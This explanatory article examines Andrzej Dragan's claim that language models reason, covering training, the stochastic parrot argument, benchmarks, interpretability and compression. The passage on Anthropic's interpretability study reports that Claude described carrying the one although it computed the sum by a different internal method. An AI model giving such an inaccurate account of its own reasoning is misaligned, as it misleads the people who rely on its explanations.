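# Andrzej Dragan's claim that large language models understand and reason

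## Who is Andrzej Dragan, and what does Dragan claim about language models?

Andrzej Dragan is a Polish theoretical physicist who argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are intelligent and do more than recombine old text. A large language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers). Engineers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and solve problems. Dragan made his case at length in *Quo vAIdis*, a book published in Polish in October 2025. Its preface introduces the subject with the question "Is artificial intelligence real intelligence?", as quoted in shortened form by the computer scientist Janusz Zalewski in *Lektury obowiązkowe*, a review for the Polish Information Processing Society.

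Dragan is a professor of physics at the University of Warsaw and a visiting professor at the National University of Singapore. Copernicus Festival's *Andrzej Dragan* (2024) lists among his subjects relativistic quantum information, the study of how motion and gravity affect the information that quantum systems carry. He writes on his university page, "I do anything quantum & relativistic". A 2023 profile from Politechnika Śląska, a technical university in Silesia, credits him with 60 scientific papers, two books, prizes for photography, and films for HBO and Netflix. Photographers know the "Dragan effect", a way of processing portraits that brings out scars and wrinkles. Bochenek (2013), in an article that Culture.pl updated in 2020, reports that Dragan describes himself in interviews as a physicist first and treats photography and film as a hobby. None of these profiles mentions research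 on AI. He did write programs when young, and in 2026, on Wykop's *Profil*, he recalled being active on the Amiga demoscene, where hobbyists competed to produce striking graphics and music on a home computer.

### How a language model writes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long inflected Polish form splits into several. The software replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates every list using the ones before it. After the final layer, the network uses the last list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

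Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Poland is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Warsaw", "Kraków" and "a", with scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The program either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Users can make the probabilities more even by raising a setting called the temperature, which divides the scores before the exponentials are calculated. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Warsaw" drops to about 74%.

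Training makes the scores sensible. Engineers show the network a stretch of real text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the true token would have scored a little higher. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true token. In the example, the penalty is 0.07 if the text continued with "Warsaw" and 4.1 if it continued with "a". The GPT model that UMCS's *Interview with ChatGPT* (2022) describes has 175 billion parameters and can take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Its makers trained it only to predict the next token.

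Training does not determine how the network gets its predictions right. The network can name the capital of Poland by remembering a phrase from the training text. Memory is of little use for completing "4,817 + 2,396 =", because that sum may appear nowhere in the text, so a network with some working method of addition would earn a lower penalty than one without. Training pushes the network towards whatever lowers the penalty. The dispute over Dragan's claim centres on whether this has produced working methods or only a very large stock of patterns that imitate them.

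After this stage, a network only continues text, and may well answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample dialogues and on people's ratings of its answers. Since about 2024 they have also relied heavily on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that succeeded.

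The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe for this with R1, a model from early 2025. PTI's *Życie ze sztuczną inteligencją* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at about 6 million dollars, against 100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version that went straight from text prediction to practice on problems with checkable answers, with no sample dialogues in between. The share of problems it solved on the first try in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

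This later training on checkable problems rewards any sequence that ends in a correct result, including one that nobody ever wrote, whereas text prediction rewards matching what people wrote. The finished model still produces one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next token" remains a fair description of the output step, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at its probabilities.

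### The stochastic parrot

Dragan's supporters and opponents both use the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues presented in March 2021. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Much of the paper concerns the problems with building ever larger models, including the energy they use, the prejudices in text scraped from the internet, and the risk that readers will assume someone means what a fluent model writes. The parrot comparison concerns the last of these. Bender and her colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

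People often shorten this to "it just copies", but the paper makes a stronger claim. A stochastic parrot can produce sentences that nobody has written before by combining old pieces in new orders, so an original poem from ChatGPT is not a counterexample. Bender and her colleagues argue that a language model has no intention to communicate, no model of the world, and no model of the reader's state of mind.

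Their reason is that the training data contain only the form of language. Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated this a year earlier with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islanders. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks, the octopus can't send a useful reply because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

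How far the argument applies depends on its premise that patterns in text, however many, don't contain enough information for a system to work out how the things described behave. Bender and Koller support this premise with a thought experiment, which won't persuade readers who think the octopus would by then have learned a good deal about bears from years of messages. The 2021 paper also predates large-scale training on problems with checkable answers. A system rewarded for correct proofs and working code is no longer trained only to match word patterns. Bender's side can reply that a checker marks answers right or wrong but still gives the system no contact with bears. That reply is stronger for bears than for arithmetic, because most of what there is to get right in arithmetic is the symbols.

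### Three senses of "understand"

In June 2023 the AI researcher Jakub Tomczak said in *The future of AI*, a Cursor article from Eindhoven's technical university, that whether ChatGPT understands the meaning of words depends on how one defines "understand". People in the Polish debate use at least three definitions, and those who use different ones can argue for a long time without actually disagreeing.

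Functional understanding, the weakest kind, is the ability to use an idea correctly in new cases, judged only by performance. An internal model is a structure that represents how something works and that the system uses to produce its answers. Conscious understanding includes the experience of grasping what is meant.

Finding the way across a city shows that functional success, an internal map and the feeling of knowing the way can occur separately. A driver who follows the road signs can reach a district she has never visited without a map in her head. A satellite navigation program has a stored map of the streets and uses it to compute a new route when a bridge closes, but hardly anyone supposes that it feels it knows the city. A tourist may feel very sure where the river is and still walk the wrong way. To a passenger, a commuter who has memorized one route looks just like a driver who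 knows the city, until roadworks close a street on that route.

The commuter is the case that matters for language models. Good answers to familiar questions could come from memory or from understanding in any sense, so problems that were not in the training data come up repeatedly in the argument. Tomczak's own example was an image generator's picture of a raccoon in an astronaut's helmet. He reasoned that the scene was too unrealistic to have been in the training data, yet the picture looked as one would expect. This is only weak evidence of functional understanding, because the internet is full of unlikely pictures and because putting a helmet on a raccoon is close to the stitching that Bender's parrot can already do.

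### What Dragan has asserted, and when

Dragan has argued about AI mostly in broadcast interviews and on stage, and few of those conversations exist in writing. The profile from Silesia describes him in 2023 only as a physicist and artist. *Always the provocateur, prof. Dragan uncompromisingly tears down our illusions*, from the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit, a Warsaw technology conference, says that the summit had presented him two years earlier as a guest on quantum mechanics and relativity, and that he had since turned to AI. The text is undated but later than the book.

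The book is therefore the most reliable source for Dragan's claims, though most of the wording quoted from it is Zalewski's. Two passages are Dragan's own. One is the question in the preface, and the other describes a program he wrote in his youth, which "learned" (the quotation marks are in the Polish) by evolution a "clever behaviour that I had not thought of, though I was the author". The program was not a language model, and the remark shows only that a program can behave in ways its programmer did not think of, which few computer scientists would dispute.

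According to Zalewski, Dragan argues that AI can solve problems absent from its training sets and is not only a "parrot" that fishes correct answers out of existing data. He explains this by saying that the systems recognise analogies, so they can handle problems whose exact wording they have never encountered. He also gives weight to data compression. Zalewski reports that by the end Dragan wants to persuade the reader that the newest models, those of 2025, are no longer mere statistical manipulation of large data sets but "something much more".

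Dragan claims, roughly, that language models of the 2025 generation solve problems that were not in their training data, that they do so by finding analogies, and that this ability is real intelligence. The first part is a claim only about functional understanding, and anyone can test it by giving the models new problems and marking their answers.

Dragan's talk of analogies goes further, since it describes how the models produce their answers. A system that recognises that two problems have the same structure must in some way register that structure, so the claim comes close to asserting an internal model. The phrase "something much more" than statistics also suggests this, but doesn't specify what the "something" is. The contrast with statistics does not quite hold, because a network can learn only from statistics and still develop a working internal method, as the addition example suggests.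 A critic who insists that the models are statistical and a physicist who insists that they are more than that may therefore both be right.

The conference organisers credit Dragan with the view that people have learned to build advanced AI but fundamentally do not understand how it works. If so, nobody is in a good position to be firm about what goes on inside a model, including Dragan and those who are sure that nothing does. This problem does not affect the functional claim, because people can mark a model's answers without knowing how it produces them.

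The organisers, paraphrasing a warning of Dragan's, also write of "algorithms that already understand human psychology better than we do" and that steer behaviour through social media. These algorithms choose what users see and need not be language models. Understanding here means predicting what people will click on, so the sense is again functional, but narrow.

Neither the quoted lines nor Zalewski's summary includes the claim that language models have conscious understanding. A reading group on Meetup advertises *Quo vAIdis* as a challenge to "our understanding of intelligence, consciousness, and control", but that is the group's description, and an author can raise the question of machine consciousness without answering yes. The phrase "real intelligence" does not settle the question either, since someone may hold that a machine reasons well but has no subjective experience. Listeners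 who object because they take "it understands" to mean "it has an inner life" are disputing a claim that Dragan has not made, as far as these sources show.

He has since stepped back from the discussion. In early June 2026 Dragan invited users of Wykop, a Polish link-sharing site, to question him on the 24th, and said he had been trying for some time to limit his public presence. In the session, *AMA Andrzej Dragan zapraszam do zadawania pytań*, he answered questions about critics of his papers on faster-than-light observers, his earnings and his current work, which included a paper with a student on detecting quantum entanglement across a black hole's horizon. These answers were among the most popular of the first hour, and none was about AI. When a user wished him further success in popularising science, he replied that he was counting on his colleagues for that, because he had already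 talked more than enough.

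## Which examples does Dragan use against the idea that models only repeat text?

Dragan starts with a program far simpler than ChatGPT that surprised its author. According to Zalewski's review, *Quo vAIdis* (PTI, 2025), this story is in the first chapter of Dragan's book, followed by games with ChatGPT and ways of fooling it. The organisers of the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit add an example from chess.

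### The program that evolved

Zalewski quotes Dragan on the program's "clever behaviour" but doesn't describe that behaviour. If the program dates from Dragan's Amiga years, which he places in "the previous millennium", it is older than any large language model. "By evolution" refers to a standard technique in which the programmer writes a candidate solution as a list of settings, along with a rule for scoring it. The computer makes many copies with small random changes, scores them, discards the worst, copies the best with new changes, and repeats.

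Small improvements add up quickly this way. Suppose a solution has twenty yes-or-no settings, and only one of the roughly one million combinations works perfectly. Guessing whole combinations at random would take about a million tries on average. But if each correct setting raises the score a little, the computer can flip one randomly chosen setting at a time and keep the flips that help. If half the settings start out wrong, this takes about sixty tries on average.

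Programmers who use the technique are often surprised by the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues (2020), collects dozens of cases. In one from the 1990s, Karl Sims was evolving simulated animals and scored them by how fast they moved. He hoped they would walk, but evolution produced tall, rigid towers that picked up a lot of speed by falling over.

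Dragan's story refutes the old argument that a program can contain nothing its author did not put there. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do, and many people still reason in a similar way. Evolved programs are counterexamples, and so are language models, because nobody writes their parameters by hand.

The story does not support a claim of understanding, even in the functional sense. Sims's towers solved one problem under one scoring rule and would have done badly in a longer race. To show functional understanding, Dragan's program would have had to use its trick correctly in situations that were not used to select it. Dragan may have had this in mind when he put "learned" in quotation marks.

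### Chess programs and their programmers

The summit's organisers give "algorithms capable of defeating human grandmasters in chess" as an example of AI that its makers do not understand, and say the programmers who wrote them might not know how to play.

The example works better with AlphaZero than with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by criteria that its engineers had refined with the help of grandmasters, so a good deal of its chess came from people. AlphaZero started with only the rules, as David Silver, Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues (2018) describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. One of its makers, Demis Hassabis, had reached master standard at thirteen, but none of his chess went into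 it. The program played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, and the results gradually corrected its estimates of which moves were promising and who was winning. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

A chess program can also handle new situations, which Sims's towers could not have done. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, so a program that had only stored old games would be lost by the middle of the game. Chess programs can win by trying out millions of continuations, but Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang, Sourabh Medapati and colleagues tested how far a network could get without doing so in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on positions from 10 million games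 that the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated. Their network estimates the value of each legal move without trying out any line of play. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people.

That is functional understanding of chess, and it did not come from the programmers. But it is weak evidence about language models, because chess has fixed rules and every game ends in a result that a computer can check, while most of what people ask ChatGPT about has neither.

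### Trick questions and unseen problems

The games with ChatGPT are the first of Dragan's examples to concern a language model, and they initially seem to support his opponents. Zalewski's review for PTI does not list the questions, but many trick questions of this sort are famous riddles with a detail changed. When asked how a farmer and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds both, older models would often add the wolf and the cabbage from the traditional puzzle and send the farmer back and forth several times. They had matched the wording of the question to the riddle it resembled, as would be expected if models only repeat text.

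Other trick questions are weaker evidence of whether a model can reason. Early versions of ChatGPT miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because the network receives the word as one or a few tokens, not as separate letters.

Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh, Hooman Shahrokhi and colleagues measured the effect of trick questions in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by adding an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy fell by about 65% for the worst-affected model and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the best at reasoning.

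But a wrong answer of this kind does not prove that the knowledge is missing. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", though they knew that the ark was Noah's. Being fooled shows that a system took a shortcut on that occasion, but not whether it can do anything else. According to Zalewski, the games in the book lead to that question, namely whether the models can solve problems that are absent from their training data.

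If a model only reproduces and splices text, its success should depend on how closely a problem resembles its training text. If it has working methods for solving problems, its success should depend on how hard the problem is, and unfamiliar wording should matter little. One correct answer to a new problem doesn't settle the question, because a parrot in Bender's sense will sometimes get one right. The strongest evidence therefore comes from problems whose solutions take many steps, all of which must be correct.

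A model may score well on a test from memory if the questions were in its training text. Developers collect that text from the internet, which includes the questions and answers of popular tests, often reworded so that a search for exact copies misses them. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da, Dean Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They matched the problems to a well-known public set in style and difficulty, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. These tended to be the models most able to reproduce the old questions word for word, as one would expect if they had memorised them. The strongest models' scores hardly dropped, so memorisation doesn't explain all good results.

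The International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 was a fair test of whether the generation of models Dragan wrote about only repeats text, because its six problems were new and each solution had to be a full written proof. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Neither solved the sixth, which nearly all the human contestants also failed. The systems had trained on many similar problems from earlier Olympiads, but nobody could have leaked the solutions to these six.

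### What Anthropic found inside a model

Marking answers shows whether a model solves new problems, but the parrot view is also a claim about how it solves them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produces its answers. They built an approximate copy of its network out of parts that are easier to interpret. Each part, called a feature, becomes active for something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then switched features on or off in the original model to check that the answer changed as predicted.

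In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Its answer, Austin, might have come from a memorised association between two Texan cities. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. They also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both memory and inference contributed.

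In another test, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted other target words, across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time and usually wrote a sentence in which that word made sense. Although the model still produced one token at a time, it selected earlier tokens to fit a later one.

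The third result concerns how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at around 92, while another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. Nobody teaches addition this way, and the calculation did not imitate human text. But when asked how it got the answer, the model imitated a school textbook's explanation and described carrying the one.

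The same last-digit features became active in a passage that contained no sum. The model had to supply the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the features for 6 plus 9 supplied the final digit. A memorised phrase could not be reused like that. The model has memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but so have people who add on paper.

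These results describe particular answers from one model, and Anthropic has an interest in its products looking clever. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other answers could still be stitched together from existing text. But the strict parrot view is that models do nothing except stitch text together, so a few well-traced exceptions are enough to refute it.

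### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence on the other side came three months later from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They avoided school mathematics because the models' training data might include the test problems. People did better on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 2025 than in 2024, but the models did worse, which suggested that their training data included some of the 2024 problems.

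The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, neither kind solved any puzzles. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped.

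Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written with Claude Opus that Lawsen later called a joke containing mistakes. Some of its points were still sound. In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple marked the models wrong for failing to solve it with six or more pairs and a boat for three, although no solution exists. Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room to list all the moves. That is true for the tallest towers but not for ten disks, which take 1,023 moves at about ten tokens each, well under the 64,000 tokens allowed.

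Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models succeeded on river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

A model can have a method and still collapse suddenly as disks are added. If it makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will finish five disks without an error in about 73% of attempts, and ten disks in about 1 in 30,000. A person who knew the method by heart would probably also go wrong if they had to dictate the 1,023 moves for ten disks without touching them. The failure does show that these models could not carry out a simple procedure reliably for as long as an ordinary computer program can.

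Another of Apple's findings is harder for Dragan to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the internet, while the Tower of Hanoi is common. The parrot view predicts that models would do better on the more common puzzle. But the river crossing may also be harder, because it requires looking ahead, while the Tower of Hanoi follows a mechanical rule. The puzzles differ in both familiarity and difficulty, so the experiment cannot show which caused the failure.

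### The proofs of 2026

Unsolved problems avoid the trouble with leaks, since no solution exists for a model to memorise. In November 2026, AI systems solved several famous ones, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain formulas are to compute, appeared the same month. The determinant and permanent of a square table of numbers illustrate it. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. A table with 30 rows has about 2.65 × 10³² products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only some 9,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take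 tens of billions of steps. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, but nobody had proved it.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23. Both releases include versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from the previous ones, so fluent writing that might persuade a tired reader can't get a flawed proof accepted.

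Proofs recombine known definitions and techniques, even when people write them. A defender of the parrot view can use this to explain the result only if splicing likely phrases tends to produce long arguments without a single error. The systems also make many attempts, and the checker rejects the bad ones, much as selection did in Dragan's old program. But that program could succeed through small changes because each improvement raised its score, while Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. If a proof has 100 steps and each offers just ten valid choices, there are 10¹⁰⁰ paths to try. A system that finds the right one must be choosing its steps well, whatever goes on inside it.

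The proofs show that the type of system Dragan described can solve problems that are absent from its training data and that very few people can solve, though they do not show that the models he described in 2025 could have done the same.

### What the models still borrow

Models have done less well on less spectacular work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results on November 17, 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and no model met it on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts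 and had trouble picking out the key findings.

These tasks come from one employer, and its own staff graded them, but a model that only repeated text would be unlikely to reach 82% of an expert's standard. Still, the habits that Epoch AI describes are what one would expect from such a model. A likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a program can check a proof, but not whether a research idea is new or which of ten findings matters most. On such questions the model relies on human text and human ratings, and a familiar answer is usually safe.

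The popular version of the parrot view, that a model copies its answers from somewhere, cannot explain the proof of a theorem that had been open for more than forty years. The version in which a model splices text and has no methods for working out answers cannot explain even how it adds 36 and 59. Theorems about tables of numbers have little bearing on the rest of Bender's argument, which is about communication and what words refer to. A more modest claim also still holds: today's models rely heavily on what others have already written when nobody can check the result automatically.

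## Do compression and analogy show intelligence, in machines as in people?

Dragan attributes the models' success on unfamiliar problems to their ability to recognise analogies and compress data. The organisers of the Perspektywy Women in Tech Summit paraphrase him as arguing that data compression can measure true intelligence. They describe it as "the ability to find deep, non-obvious analogies and patterns".

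Data that follow a pattern can be described more briefly. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 fill a megabyte as a text file, but the instruction "write 01 half a million times" describes them completely. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no such summary. An analogy can shorten the description of two sets of facts at once. The force between two electric charges and the gravitational force between two masses both fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. Anyone who notices this can replace two tables of measurements with one formula and a constant for each force.

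A program can shorten a file by exploiting shallow patterns, such as a repeated phrase, so compression alone does not show intelligence. Dragan's argument therefore depends on which patterns a good compressor has found.

### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits while letting a program recover the original exactly. It gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. If a predictor gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code is −log₂(p) bits long. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. As Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip*, doubling the probability of the token that comes next saves one bit.

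Suppose a program with a vocabulary of 1,024 words has to store the sentence "The Moon orbits the Earth". A poor predictor treats every word as equally likely at every step, while a good one has learned some grammar and astronomy.

| Next word | Poor predictor | Cost | Good predictor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Moon | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/64 | 6 bits |
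| orbits | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| the | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Earth | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 50 bits | | 15 bits |

Arithmetic coding comes very close to these totals. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual word, divides that part among the possible second words, and so on. After five words, the good predictor's interval has a width of 1/8 × 1/64 × 1/16 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/32,768, and about 15 binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. To recover the sentence, the decoder uses the same predictor to rebuild the intervals and, at each step, picks the word whose interval contains the number.

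Training on text prediction minimises the same quantity, because the penalty for each token is this logarithm in a different base. Ryan Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) describes the training penalty as the average number of bits the model needs per token. Dragan therefore has good reason to treat a language model as a compressor.

### The Hutter Prize

In 2006, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched the contest that Dragan cites. Entrants now compress the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the motive: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers." Compressing text well is hard because a program has to find regularities in it.

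The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program along with that of the compressed file. Programs may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory, no graphics processors, and about 50 hours on an ordinary computer. A winner must beat the record by at least 1%, and each 1% earns 5,000 euros. In June 2026 the record was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original file's size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. The record may not last, since James Bowery (2026), who helps run the contest, wrote in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* that entries were arriving at thirty times the earlier rate.

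Ordinary zip programs also compress text, and nobody supposes that they understand it. They replace a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence and give frequent symbols shorter codes. In the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which Matt Mahoney runs with the same Wikipedia file and looser hardware limits, the zip-style program gzip compresses the file to about 323 million bytes, nearly three times the size fx2-cmix achieves. Compression alone is no sign of intelligence, so Dragan's argument has to rest on the part of compression that repeated strings cannot explain.

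Even that part need not come from understanding. The documentation of *fx2-cmix* lists language processing, a dictionary method and a new order for the Wikipedia articles among its main changes from the previous winner. In *The Hutter Prize*, Alex Fraser (2026) of the Technical University of Munich writes that the language processing consists of simple steps such as tagging parts of speech and reducing words to their stems. Fraser notes that winners often exploit Wikipedia's formatting, and argues that a deep grasp of meaning would add more to the program's size than it saved. Knowing where Marie Curie was born might save ten bits in one place, while a rule about how Wikipedia writes its links saves a little in millions of places.

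The rules also allow a program that works only on this one file, so it can win without even functional understanding, which requires success in new cases.

Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. A program that knew the true probability of every possible reply could choose its replies just as a person would. The prize winner fx2-cmix averages 0.89 bits per character, below the roughly 1 bit that Claude Shannon estimated for written English in 1950. But it is hard to tell how close the prize winners have come to ideal compression, because the Wikipedia file is easier to compress than ordinary prose. It is full of markup and includes thousands of nearly identical articles about American towns.

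### Finding rules or storing text

Large language models compress text far better than gzip if you ignore the size of the model. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, reduced a file of Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for gzip. It also reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

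Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, so it can hardly have stored the photographs and recordings. It must have picked up patterns from the bytes it had just read. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence, because the articles were probably in the training data. Chinchilla's parameters also take up about 140 gigabytes, and including them would make the compressed file about 140 times as large as the original.

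The Hutter Prize rules out this kind of cheating by counting the size of the program as well as the compressed file, so memorising the text only moves it from the file into the program. But *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that the same rule excludes large models. If one model is a terabyte larger than another and saves a hundredth of a bit per byte, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings make up for its extra size.

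A compressor can avoid sending a large network by learning as it reads. Tommy He's tufazip starts with a small network that takes up 4.33 million bytes. It predicts a stretch of the Wikipedia file, encodes it and then learns from it. The decoder repeats the same learning in the same order, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the final network of 163 million parameters. The total was 105,388,353 bytes, including the starting network and the decoder.

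Tufazip cannot have stored a passage before predicting it, apart from what the starting network contains. Most of its saving must therefore come from regularities that carry over from earlier passages to later ones, though some of these are formatting and stock phrases. Shane Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that the program needs about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors, so it does not qualify for the prize. Downing adds that a dozen programs do better by combining several methods.

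A language model can also store only a limited amount of text. John Morris, Chawin Sitawarin, Chuan Guo and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained it on some 15 trillion tokens, which would fill more than 6,000 gigabytes even at the compression rate of the Hutter record. The model can therefore retain less than a thousandth of its training text word for word, though that fraction may include widely copied passages.

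In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang, Jinghan Zhang, Zifei Shan and colleagues tested whether language models that compress text better also solve more problems. They measured how many bits per character about 30 models needed to compress recent text, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and compared this with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. In each area, models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost a straight line (a correlation of about −0.95).

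This is the best evidence for Dragan's measure, but a model's size and the amount of its training data affect both its compression and its scores. The correlation also comes from models trained mostly to predict text. Later training on problems with checkable answers made DeepSeek's experimental model much better at mathematics, but such training need not improve a model's prediction of ordinary text, so a compression score would probably not reflect most of the gain.

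### Copernicus and Kepler

According to Zalewski's review for PTI, Dragan also gives Copernicus's theory as an example of compression. The theory used the same observations as earlier ones but described the motion of the planets much more simply.

Historians dispute the popular belief that Copernicus significantly simplified Ptolemy's astronomy. Otto Neugebauer rejected it in *The Exact Sciences in Antiquity* (1957). Ptolemy had placed each planet on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger circle. This explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Copernicus explained it by the Earth's own motion around the Sun, so he no longer needed the five large epicycles. But he insisted on using only uniform circular motion, and therefore had to add small epicycles to match the planets' changing speeds. His complete theory of 1543 was about as complicated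 as Ptolemy's. Owen Gingerich compared almanacs based on the two systems in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) and found errors of similar size.

A compressor that uses a theory to store observations must store both the theory and the corrections needed to recover the observations exactly. Copernicus made neither much shorter, but he did remove a coincidence. Ptolemy's model of each of the five planets included a motion synchronized with the Sun's, and Copernicus replaced all five motions with one yearly motion of the Earth. Recognizing this deep and non-obvious pattern saves only a few numbers.

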